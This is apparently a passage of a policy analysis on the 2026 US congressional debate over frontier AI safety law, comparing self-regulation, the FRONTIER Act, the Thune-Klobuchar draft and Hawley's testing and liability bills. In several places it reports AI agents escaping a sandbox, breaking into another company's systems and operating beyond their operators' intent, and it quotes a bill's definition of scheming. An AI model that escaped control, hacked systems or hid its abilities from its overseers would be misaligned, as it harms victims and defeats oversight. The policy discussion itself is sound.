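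Congress seldom needs to understand a technology in detail to regulate it. Its members cannot certify an airliner or judge a drug trial, so they set the goal in law and leave the technical work to agencies that hire specialists. Congress could do the same for AI, or it could require companies to admit outside evaluators. Johnson's point about expertise is a strong argument against a detailed statute, but a much weaker one against a statute that puts qualified people in charge of checking.

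Deferring to the companies' knowledge is also awkward because some of the people Johnson considered best qualified had just told him that they wanted government involvement. He could fairly answer that the executives disagreed about what it should be, since Zuckerberg and Huang opposed what Amodei and Altman were asking for. But companies in an industry rarely all agree on the rules they want, and if a Speaker waits until they do, any one of them can block the rules.

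A company may also know about a danger and fail to act on it. Before the breach, OpenAI had an early internal warning and suitable monitoring software, but it did not make good use of either. Congress had no insight that OpenAI lacked, but the company needed a stronger reason to use what it already had.

Vance's complaint about defensive tools shows how hard it is to define responsible self-policing. He said that Anthropic's newest models were powerful hacking tools and that companies desperate to defend themselves could not get the tools they needed. This is a real problem, and Ogles and Ramirez had raised a similar one in August. But the abilities that help a defender find a weakness also help an attacker, which is a reason to restrict access. Anthropic is policing itself when it holds a model back, and Vance was objecting to the effect of this on defenders.

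Tillis proposed a more developed version of industry leadership. Roll Call reported that he rejected Trump's word "hoax" and wanted the companies to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves. They would then tell Congress what they needed so that violators would face consequences, and Congress could write some of the rules into law. The American securities industry has a somewhat similar system, in which an industry body, FINRA, writes and enforces rules for brokers, but federal law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises FINRA. Tillis's plan would use the companies' expertise without relying on their goodwill, but it would need the kind of law that Johnson was in no hurry to pass.

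### Can one company slow down alone?

Downing said that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work "in their own shops", and concluded that there must be "something else going on there". Sacks had said much the same on the night Amodei published his essay. They were right that the law allows companies to stop, but stopping is commercially difficult.

Suppose two companies are evenly matched, and each can either release its next model now or test it for six more months. Both would prefer that both wait, because the world would be safer and neither would lose ground. But a company that releases now can take customers from a rival that waits, and avoids losing its own to a rival that releases. Each does better by releasing now whatever the other does, so both release, even though both would have preferred to wait together. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A chief executive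 in this situation can sincerely want a slowdown and still not slow down, so Downing's inference does not follow.

Real companies have somewhat more freedom. One that is three months ahead can spend roughly three months on safety without falling behind. Amodei had applied the same reasoning to the American lead over China. Some precautions also take little time, such as admitting outside evaluators, which Anthropic had promised to do on its own. Customers may also pay for a model they trust not to attack anyone. Johnson and Sacks could have pressed the companies harder to take such steps. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, an opinion piece from September 16, complained that nobody had named a single forthcoming model that would arrive later because of the new mood. The companies could at least have announced such a delay, even one of only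 a few weeks.

A bigger problem is that one company's restraint does not make its rivals' models any safer. If Anthropic stopped building models, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would continue, and the public would face nearly the same risk with one fewer cautious developer. Vance's advice to stop building Frankenstein therefore works only if every company follows it. This argument is also very convenient for a company that does not want to stop, and it would justify almost any behavior short of the worst in the industry.

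The companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but antitrust law is an obstacle because a pact to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a particular arrangement, but private parties could still sue. Only Congress could grant a secure exemption, so a joint slowdown would need some government help even if the companies wrote all the terms. Altman asked for a different kind of help, saying in a post quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) that the companies would need the government "for international coordination".

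Johnson's closed-door meeting partly addressed this. When rival companies meet in front of the president, each can more easily believe that the others will keep a promise, and by the end of the month they had signed one. A promise helps less if nobody can check whether companies are keeping it or punish those that break it.

### The powers the government already has

Trump's claim that the government could already control the companies had some basis. He said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News noted that the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. A company that has faced such actions will probably take White House requests seriously.

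Trump gave an example of such a call in a CBS interview published on November 8. He said that someone had reported the leader of a major AI company for "doing something bad with AI", and that a warning about jail changed the leader's behavior. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026) pointed out that he named neither the leader nor the company and that his account was unverified. The account may be true, but it is weak evidence that existing powers are enough.

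The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's staff thought Claude's targets were simulated, so a prosecutor would have trouble proving that any person intended the break-ins. The victims could sue for negligence, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about safety. None of these laws imposes a general duty to test a frontier model before releasing it.

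Criminal law also mostly works after the harm is done. That is good enough for fraud, where courts can order repayment and the threat of prison deters others. It is much less adequate if the harm is a disabled power grid, or if executives honestly believe their system is safe and so have no reason to fear prison until it proves dangerous.

Another limit of relying on "a strong and smart president" is that Trump's term ends in January 2029. Republicans who trust him to threaten the right executives might not want his successor to have the same discretion, unconstrained by any law on what the companies must do or when the government may step in.

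### The suspicion that companies want to shut out rivals

Brad Knott of North Carolina, a former federal prosecutor, made this argument most directly among the Republicans in Congress. In *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026), he said he distrusted large companies that wanted to use "big government to suppress competition". He likened this to Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Apple demanding sweeping rules for the whole technology sector. He thought keeping AI safe required "more than one option". Downing hinted at a hidden motive but did not name it. Outside Congress, Sacks had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated campaign tied to the election and to growing competition from open-source AI.

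Regulation can work this way. If an audit costs $10 million, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, while a start-up with $20 million in the bank may have to close. The established company then has one less competitor, so it gains from the rule even though it also has to pay for an audit.

Whether this would happen with AI depends on who has to comply. The original FRONTIER Act put its main duties on large frontier developers, which would spare most start-ups. The suspicion is more convincing where a rule would hurt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A strict shutdown requirement, for example, could favor Anthropic and OpenAI, which can switch off models kept on their own servers, over competitors that publish their models and cannot recall every copy. Lawmakers who share Knott's concern should look closely at provisions like that.

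The theory doesn't fit the facts of the warnings well, though. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to deliver his warning. Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block its own models, which could cost it far more than an audit. Vance had spoken of a Trojan horse on September 14, but he said on the podcast that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest and that the appeal was "not about regulatory capture". Trump's version also undermined the theory. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", but companies trying to beat their competitors would be unlikely to ask for rules that would ruin them.

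The companies' motives matter less than Knott and Downing implied. A company can sincerely fear its own product and also hope that the rules suit its business. Whatever its motives, Congress would have to decide whether a particular rule reduces the danger at an acceptable cost to smaller firms.

### Where Johnson and Trump differ

Johnson and Trump both opposed a moratorium, but only Johnson made a sustained case for self-regulation. In his posts, Trump claimed power over the companies for the president, and Kight and colleagues described him as insisting that he alone should have the authority to regulate AI. Johnson made no such claim. He accepted that AI could get out of control without guardrails, and he left room for Congress to legislate.

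But Johnson could help meet his own condition for acting, that someone first find a solution. Obernolte and Trahan had already written the FRONTIER Act, and the Speaker can press committee chairs to take up and improve a bill. Obernolte gave Johnson some justification for waiting by doubting that a few more weeks in session in September would produce a law. But Obernolte also told reporters, "The sooner we can act, the better," and warned of a "Chernobyl moment". He thought Trump was objecting to excessive regulation, not to all oversight.

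Thune gave a similar account after speaking privately with Trump. He said on September 23 that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails and was reacting partly to "paranoia and noise" (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). As Thune understood it, Trump would rather have the companies secure their systems than have Congress or the administration do it. Thune was trying to win support for a bill that Trump could veto, so he had good reason to describe the president as persuadable. Trump had also repeated his opposition to new rules in a speech at the United Nations the day before. Still, Thune was probably right that Trump preferred to leave security to the companies. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office, but he issued a fuller one in June 2026. On September 29 he signed the voluntary commitment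 with the executives, and he had given no public sign that he would accept a law.

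## The view of Thune and Cruz that Congress should pass a narrow safety law

Thune wanted Congress to pass a law. On September 14, his first day back after a five-week break, he told reporters that "Congress has a job to do". When they asked whether AI threatened humanity's existence, he spoke of "potential consequential risks" and said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." Kight and colleagues reported that by guardrails he meant legislation with a "light touch". *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) quoted him the same day arguing that Congress could deal with the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead".

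Thune knew the subject better than most of his colleagues. He had worked on AI bills for years, and Kight noted that he would have chaired the Commerce Committee again if he had not become majority leader. Amodei called him about AI safety before publishing his September essay, and the two discussed Thune's bill. Thune told Kight he thought the threats were real.

### What a light touch would mean

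Thune did not define the phrase. Judging by his remarks and the reported terms of his bill, he wanted a law that covered only frontier models and the worst harms they might cause, and that let companies choose their own precautions. Such a law would place no new duties on a hospital that uses AI to schedule appointments or a start-up that builds an app on another company's model. The opposite approach would resemble drug regulation, under which a company cannot sell a drug until the government approves it.

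Deseret News' *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026) quoted Thune as saying, "You don't want to stifle innovation." He added that Congress should also make sure someone deals with "the more advanced threats". There is a good case that a narrow law could do both. Training a frontier model is so expensive that writing a safety plan adds little to the cost. A serious accident might also hurt the American lead more than rules would, if frightened voters then demanded a halt. Italy, for example, shut down its nuclear power plants in the years after Chernobyl. Thune did not make this argument, but it fits Obernolte's warning about a "Chernobyl moment".

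Thune's phrase "without in any way harming" is still too strong. Engineers who prepare evidence for the government have less time to build models, and an order blocking a release could delay a company by months. Thune could more safely have said that the law would do little harm compared with the damage it might prevent.

### How Cruz came to support a safety bill

Cruz was a less obvious sponsor. In 2024 he was one of a few Republican senators who kept AI measures out of must-pass legislation, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). One of the bills he objected to would have established the government's AI Safety Institute in law. The bills had broad support from both parties and industry, but Cruz saw them as extending the Biden administration's approach to regulation. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary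 waivers from federal rules.

A year later Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on legislation about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported the post on September 10, two days after Coxon's resignation. Cruz had not necessarily changed his mind about regulation in general, since a senator can want AI companies to prevent their models from helping someone build a biological weapon and still oppose federal rules on how banks or employers use AI.

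He also wanted a bill that could pass. In June he told Politico that a planned committee session on AI bills was "designed to move legislation that has a real chance of passing into law", and he was reportedly considering July 29 for it, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

His description of the bill left out break-ins by AI agents, the danger that had brought the subject to Congress. The summer's break-ins had no connection to biological or nuclear weapons. If the final text had matched his post, OpenAI would have had no new duties concerning an agent that escaped its sandbox and attacked another company. However, a post on X is not a reliable source for a bill's definitions, and Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models".

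### The reported terms of the Thune-Klobuchar bill

The senators appear not to have released the bill's text by early December. The public knows the bill mainly from what lobbyists, the senators and their aides told reporters in September, when the terms were still under negotiation.

The bill would require companies that create frontier models to report any serious risks with those models and draw up plans to address them. Nobody reported how the bill would define a frontier model, so it is unclear whether a smaller developer would have to comply. Kight wrote that the bill "puts the onus on tech companies", which fits Thune's idea of a light touch, since the government would not prescribe the precautions.

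According to Rozen, the negotiators were considering a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The idea comes from negligence law, under which a shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked may have to pay a customer who slips. A court normally examines the shopkeeper's conduct only after someone gets hurt, but the draft would let the secretary of commerce ask an AI developer for proof of its precautions before any harm occurred.

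Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. If a $20 million safeguard would lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would prevent $100 million in damage on average, so refusing to pay for it would be unreasonable. For frontier AI, nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably. A duty of care can adapt to better safety methods more easily than a detailed statute can, but a company may not know whether it has met the duty until an official or a judge decides.

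Rozen's sources also said the secretary could send government auditors to test companies' products. If the government tried to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and no reports mentioned fines. Without penalties or a workable power to block a release, a company could ignore its own plan with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

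Aides told Roll Call that the bill builds on the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), which Thune and Klobuchar introduced in November 2023. The Commerce Committee approved that bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

The older bill sorted AI systems mostly by how people used them. Its strictest rules covered "critical-impact" systems, such as those that manage critical infrastructure or affect decisions in criminal justice. Organizations that deployed these systems would have had to assess the risks and self-certify that they met testing standards set by the Commerce Department. The bill also addressed research on tracing the origin of online content and notices telling people when a large website used generative AI.

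The 2026 version focuses on developers and the most capable models. This is an improvement for the risks at issue in September, because an agent that breaks out of a test environment can do damage before anyone deploys it, and a law based on uses could easily miss it. But the new bill would do less about harm from ordinary AI systems, such as a faulty program that affects prison sentences.

### The dispute over testing before release

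Thune told Kight that Democrats had two main objections to the bill. The first was that it made testing models before release optional for companies, while Democrats wanted to require it. Klobuchar, the bill's other lead sponsor, had said in a statement on September 14 that oversight "includes requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". Thune was still describing such tests as optional nine days later, so the two sponsors may have disagreed about one of the bill's central terms.

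This seems to conflict with the report that the secretary could send auditors. Perhaps auditors would come only when the government had doubts about a company, while routine tests before release stayed voluntary. Or the senators may have changed the draft between the two reports.

Kight's article gives no specific reason for Thune's preference, but it follows from his wish to keep the law light. A compulsory test can delay a release, especially if companies have to wait because the government has too few qualified testers. The largest developers were already cooperating with voluntary reviews, so a mandate might add paperwork without adding many tests. Once a law requires a test, officials may also face pressure to block any model with a disappointing result, and testing could gradually become licensing.

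Cantwell made the Democrats' case on the Senate floor on September 15. She wanted "independent testing and real safeguards", and told her colleagues to stop saying that "the industry can do what it wants". A letter to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, went further the next day. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), and its signers ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits and wanted the government rather than the companies to set safety standards.

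The Democrats have the better argument here. Optional tests work well for companies that are already careful, but developers that are in a hurry or expect a bad result have the most reason to decline. Requiring companies to take a test also burdens them much less than requiring them to pass it. Congress could limit the delay that worries Republicans by giving testers a fixed number of days, then letting the company release its model unless the government had separate legal grounds to stop it.

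But pre-deployment testing alone would not have prevented the summer's attack on Hugging Face. The models that attacked it were already undergoing tests, and one was a research prototype that OpenAI had not released. A law that applies only shortly before a release would not cover the weeks or months in which a company uses a powerful model internally.

### The dispute over rulemaking

The second objection came from Cantwell, who wanted the Commerce Department to have rulemaking authority, the power to turn a general law into specific binding rules. For example, Congress could tell developers to secure their test environments, and the department could then specify how. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then issues a final version that companies can challenge in court.

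Thune worried that a narrow safety law would give the executive branch too much power. An agency can stretch such a law over time, and a future president might use safety rules to favor some companies or punish others. Republicans had often accused agencies of doing this under Biden. Democrats had reason to share the worry in 2026, since Trump's appointees would write the first rules.

But the reported alternative would also leave the executive with a lot of power. Under the duty of care, a commerce secretary could demand proof of "reasonable" precautions without first saying publicly what was reasonable. A secretary who disliked one company could demand more proof from it than from its rivals. Published rules apply to everyone. Companies also have a better chance of overturning rules that go too far since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear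 laws. Thune's concern is therefore a stronger reason to limit what Commerce may write rules about than to deny it the power altogether. His 2023 bill gave the department a limited role of this kind, setting the testing standards.

### The FRONTIER Act

In the House, Obernolte and Trahan had already worked out a version of that compromise, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party. The bill came out of a broader framework called the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Obernolte's reasoning was close to Thune's. He said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI". His Republican co-sponsor, Scott Franklin of Florida, stressed that it covered only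 "the handful of companies" with the most advanced models. Ripon Advance quoted both men in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives companies more duties as they get bigger:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents.
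- A *large frontier developer* has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety plan and follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A *very large frontier developer* has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also let a government-licensed organization assess its safety work continuously.

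The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do so by helping someone make a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. This definition is much broader than the biological and nuclear threats Cruz mentioned.

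The safety plan, which the bill calls a *frontier AI framework*, must explain how the company identifies dangerous abilities and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover outside assessment, the security of the model's parameters and the response to incidents. The annual auditor checks whether the company follows its plan. A company could pass that check by writing an easy plan, so the licensed assessor of a very large developer has to judge whether the plan is good enough. Both get access to the records, systems and staff they reasonably need. That access would have helped with the complaint by Casar and his colleagues that OpenAI and Anthropic released no logs.

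The House standard for "good enough" is fairly loose. A company must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass easily, because its expected loss would be only $1 billion. If a $20 million safeguard could halve that chance, it would prevent $500 million in damage on average. A duty of care would probably require the safeguard, but the House standard by itself would not. The Senate draft may therefore be stricter on this point, even though it is generally the lighter of the two.

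A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system, write minimum requirements for the safety plans, license the assessors and receive incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", and the bill does limit it to listed subjects. Trahan said she wanted responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

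The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them, which looks like a mistake. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the computing threshold, and only Congress could then bring it back under the law.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day. For most other violations the maximum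 would be $1 million a day, so one lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is a significant sum but would not ruin a company that has spent at least $10 billion on AI.

### One model release under both bills

Suppose both bills have become law and all their deadlines have passed. A very large developer starts using a new model internally in March and releases it on June 1. On June 10 it learns that an agent running on the model has escaped its control and is disrupting a hospital's computers, putting patients in immediate danger.

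| Date | FRONTIER Act | Thune-Klobuchar bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Before March | Register, publish a safety plan, hire the yearly auditor and a licensed assessor | Take reasonable precautions and prove it if the commerce secretary asks |
| March to May | Assess the model under the plan, and send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | Report serious risks and plan how to address them; unclear whether internal use counts |
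| Before June 1 | Use the assessment, including outside work, to decide on release; no compulsory government test | Government testing optional |
| June 1 | Publish a transparency report by this date, with the risk assessments and their results | No known report due on release |
| June 11 | Tell law enforcement within 24 hours | No known deadline |
| June 13 | Report the incident to Commerce within 72 hours | No known deadline |
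| After June 13 | Assessor must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of identifying it; the secretary may then suspend the model | Government might be able to block the model, with a role for federal courts |

Neither bill would make a company wait for government approval. The FRONTIER Act would require the licensed assessor to report at least every six months but not to sign off on each release, so a company could release a model between reports. If the assessor decided that a new model's abilities had invalidated its earlier findings, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report, which could come too late for an agent that spreads quickly.

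The House bill would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable if it counted as loss of control, whatever the damage. But the 72-hour deadline starts only when a company has enough information to believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI announced its responsibility two days after its own alarm, within the limit. The deadline would have done little about the earlier failure to notice what the agents were doing. The quarterly summaries and the assessor's access to internal systems would have been more likely to help, because they do not depend on the company first recognizing an emergency. The bill also does not define loss of control, which could cause disputes over cases like Anthropic's, where Claude was following instructions to attack but was mistaken about its target.

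The schedule is slow for such a fast-changing technology. If the president had signed the FRONTIER Act on January 1, 2027, the department would have had until the end of June to write its first rules. Existing large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish their plans and hire auditors. The duty to hire a licensed assessor would have begun up to a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take the work. Amodei feared an internet-wide botnet within six to twelve months of September 2026, and most of these protections would have arrived after that. The transparency report and the 24-hour report to law enforcement have no waiting period.

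### Where the bills stood by December

The Senate talks had looked promising in the second week of September. In a September 9 blog post, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators could not agree on how far to go. Klobuchar was trying to recruit more Democrats, including Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware, before reintroducing the bill.

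By September 29 the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that without a bipartisan agreement any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, adding, "I'm frustrated by that." A later headline from Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill but that unspecified disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, so it may have found the bill too weak, but that is a guess. The senators do not appear to have introduced the bill by early December.

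The FRONTIER Act had a number, H.R. 9925, and a full text, but it had hardly advanced either. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September 9. Whitford (2026), in *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*, reported on July 1 that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the chairman of Energy and Commerce, wanted Congress to produce a framework before the end of the year and saw a recent bipartisan House proposal as a possible starting point. By December Trahan had revised her bill to let the government block dangerous models more easily, and Obernolte had not signed on.

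Thune and Cruz probably had their best chance to pass a light-touch law in September, when they controlled the Senate schedule and the committee. From January, Democrats will decide which bills come up, and Cantwell's demands for mandatory testing and rulemaking authority will be harder to refuse. Republicans will still have enough votes to block a bill in the Senate, so the parties will have to compromise on much the same points.

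## The Republicans who want mandatory tests and shutdown powers

Thune wanted testing before release to be optional, but Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted to require it for frontier models and to make companies liable for break-ins by their AI agents. In the House, Nathaniel Moran of Texas backed a bill that would let the government order a company to shut down its model. Hawley and Moran both found Democratic partners, but neither appears to have recruited another Republican.

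| Bill | Republican backers | Democratic partner | Main requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | 1 (Hawley) | Richard Blumenthal | Take part in federal testing before releasing a model | At least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | 1 (Moran) | Ted Lieu | Be able to shut a model down, and do so if ordered | Up to $2 million a day for lacking the ability, up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
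| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | 1 (Hawley) | Chris Murphy | Answer in court for hacking by AI agents | Criminal and civil liability |

The American Institute of Physics' tracking page for the testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, listed no Republican co-sponsors in November 2025. Ten months later, Roll Call reported that "at least one Republican" supported mandatory testing, and named only Hawley. Some other Republicans were sympathetic. Kennedy and Patronis favored some kind of kill switch, and Young had asked for security talks with developers. Rozen reported on September 10 that Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had called on Johnson to convene a special session on AI.

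### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley was attacking the AI industry long before the summer's breaches. He and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their bill on September 29, 2025, so this September's panic does not explain his interest, though ambition may explain some of it. In January, Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) described him as a possible presidential candidate who was betting that worries about children, jobs and rising costs could turn his party against Big Tech.

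The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. The department is a reasonable choice because the bill calls for classified tests, and the department already employs scientists who can do classified work at its laboratories, which design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Trahan, by contrast, wanted AI safety handled where the public could see it.

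The testers would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists five main kinds:

- loss of control;
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure, such as the power grid;
- *scheming*, meaning that the system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do;
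- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets.

Testers can at least attempt the first four. For example, they can put a model in a simulated power plant and see whether anyone can trick it into causing a blackout. They can't test the last in a laboratory, because a model's effect on wages depends on what thousands of employers do with it.

A company would have to give the department the materials it needed, which could include the model's code, training data and parameters. Testers would attack the model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expected real attackers to use, then send the company a report on the risks. The department would also have to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

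The bill requires companies to take part in the program but not to pass a test. It does not let the department block a model because of a bad result, so in this respect it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That should reassure Republicans who fear that testing will turn into licensing. But the bill sets no time limit on testing and leaves unclear whether a company must wait for the results before it releases a model. If officials decided that taking part meant finishing the tests, a backlog could delay a release for months even if no one had found a danger.

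Small companies have a better reason to object. The bill has no revenue threshold, and it covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a qualifying system, which could include a start-up that adapts a large open-weight model. The fine is at least $1 million a day, which is the maximum for most violations of the FRONTIER Act. Knott's suspicion of rules that crush smaller competitors applies fairly well to this bill. Many Republicans would also dislike a clause requiring the department to develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", although the clause would not nationalize anything by itself.

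The bill might have helped with the Hugging Face attack. It bans only deployment outside the company, but developers must take part in the program once they start training a qualifying model. Officials could therefore have examined OpenAI's research prototype while the company was still using it internally. The definition of loss of control also covers Anthropic's cases, because it includes a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The definition may be too broad, since it also includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which describes a chatbot that ignores an instruction to keep its answer short.

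Hawley pushed for the bill again in September. On September 9 he wrote to OpenAI asking for details of the breach, and then he and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By then the bill had spent almost a year in Cruz's Commerce Committee. On September 29 Hawley argued in The Washington Post that national security required mandatory testing before release.

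He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally, which he welcomed, and that he wanted to "firm it up so we know that it's going to be done". This is probably his best argument to Republicans who trust Trump. This administration or the next could easily end an informal program, and a company can stop cooperating whenever the results become inconvenient.

### Who pays when an agent breaks in

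Hawley's other plan relies on courts instead of testers. In September 2025, he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), he pointed out that parents can sue when a defective toy car injures their child, and asked why AI should be different. A year later, he applied the same idea to AI agents that hack.

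Hawley made the case on September 30 at a hearing on "rogue AI" held by a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that he chairs. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, as quoted in Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). He had invited Altman but not subpoenaed him, and Altman declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists the witnesses as the heads of METR and two other AI research groups, a law professor and an executive from Dragos, an industrial security company.

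The next day he and Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, presented the AI Agent Accountability Act. It is unclear whether they filed it then. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had introduced it, while Hawley's own release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced". 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, described the main terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in three ways:

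- The operator of an agent, the person or company that puts it to work, would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions.
- The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could bring cases against both.

The second change would matter most because prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown University law professor at the hearing, also raised the difficulty of proving intent. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it, so the dispute would be about its precautions. Its lawyers could cite the sandbox it had tested, and prosecutors the monitoring software it had not run.

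Murphy said that executives might go to prison. That would be harsh if they merely should have known about the danger, since American criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. For civil claims, the bill is milder than Hawley's slogan, "You break it, you pay for it." A company that took reasonable precautions would owe nothing, even if its agent did $50 million in damage. The slogan better fits *strict liability*, which Ohm urged Congress to adopt for AI developers and under which the company would owe the full amount however careful it had been.

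This idea is the closest of Hawley's to the White House's position. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that by October the administration also preferred lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubted that current law covered rogue agents. Anyone who wants lawsuits to replace regulation should want Congress to settle who is liable. A case filed on September 29 may show how far existing law reaches. Liu reported that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking the court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

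Liability gives companies a reason to be careful and lets them decide how. But the threat of damages deters a company less once the harm exceeds what it could pay, and Amodei was worried about harm costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Hawley was therefore sensible to want tests as well.

### The Lieu-Moran shutdown bill

Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, a week after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The draft published as U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, three days before the disclosure, so they did not write it in response.

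The first of the bill's two parts would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or fully shut down their most powerful systems. Tom's Hardware reported that it covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. It would therefore exempt start-ups, which Hawley's testing bill would not. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Homeland Security Department, would write the detailed rules and update the definitions every year.

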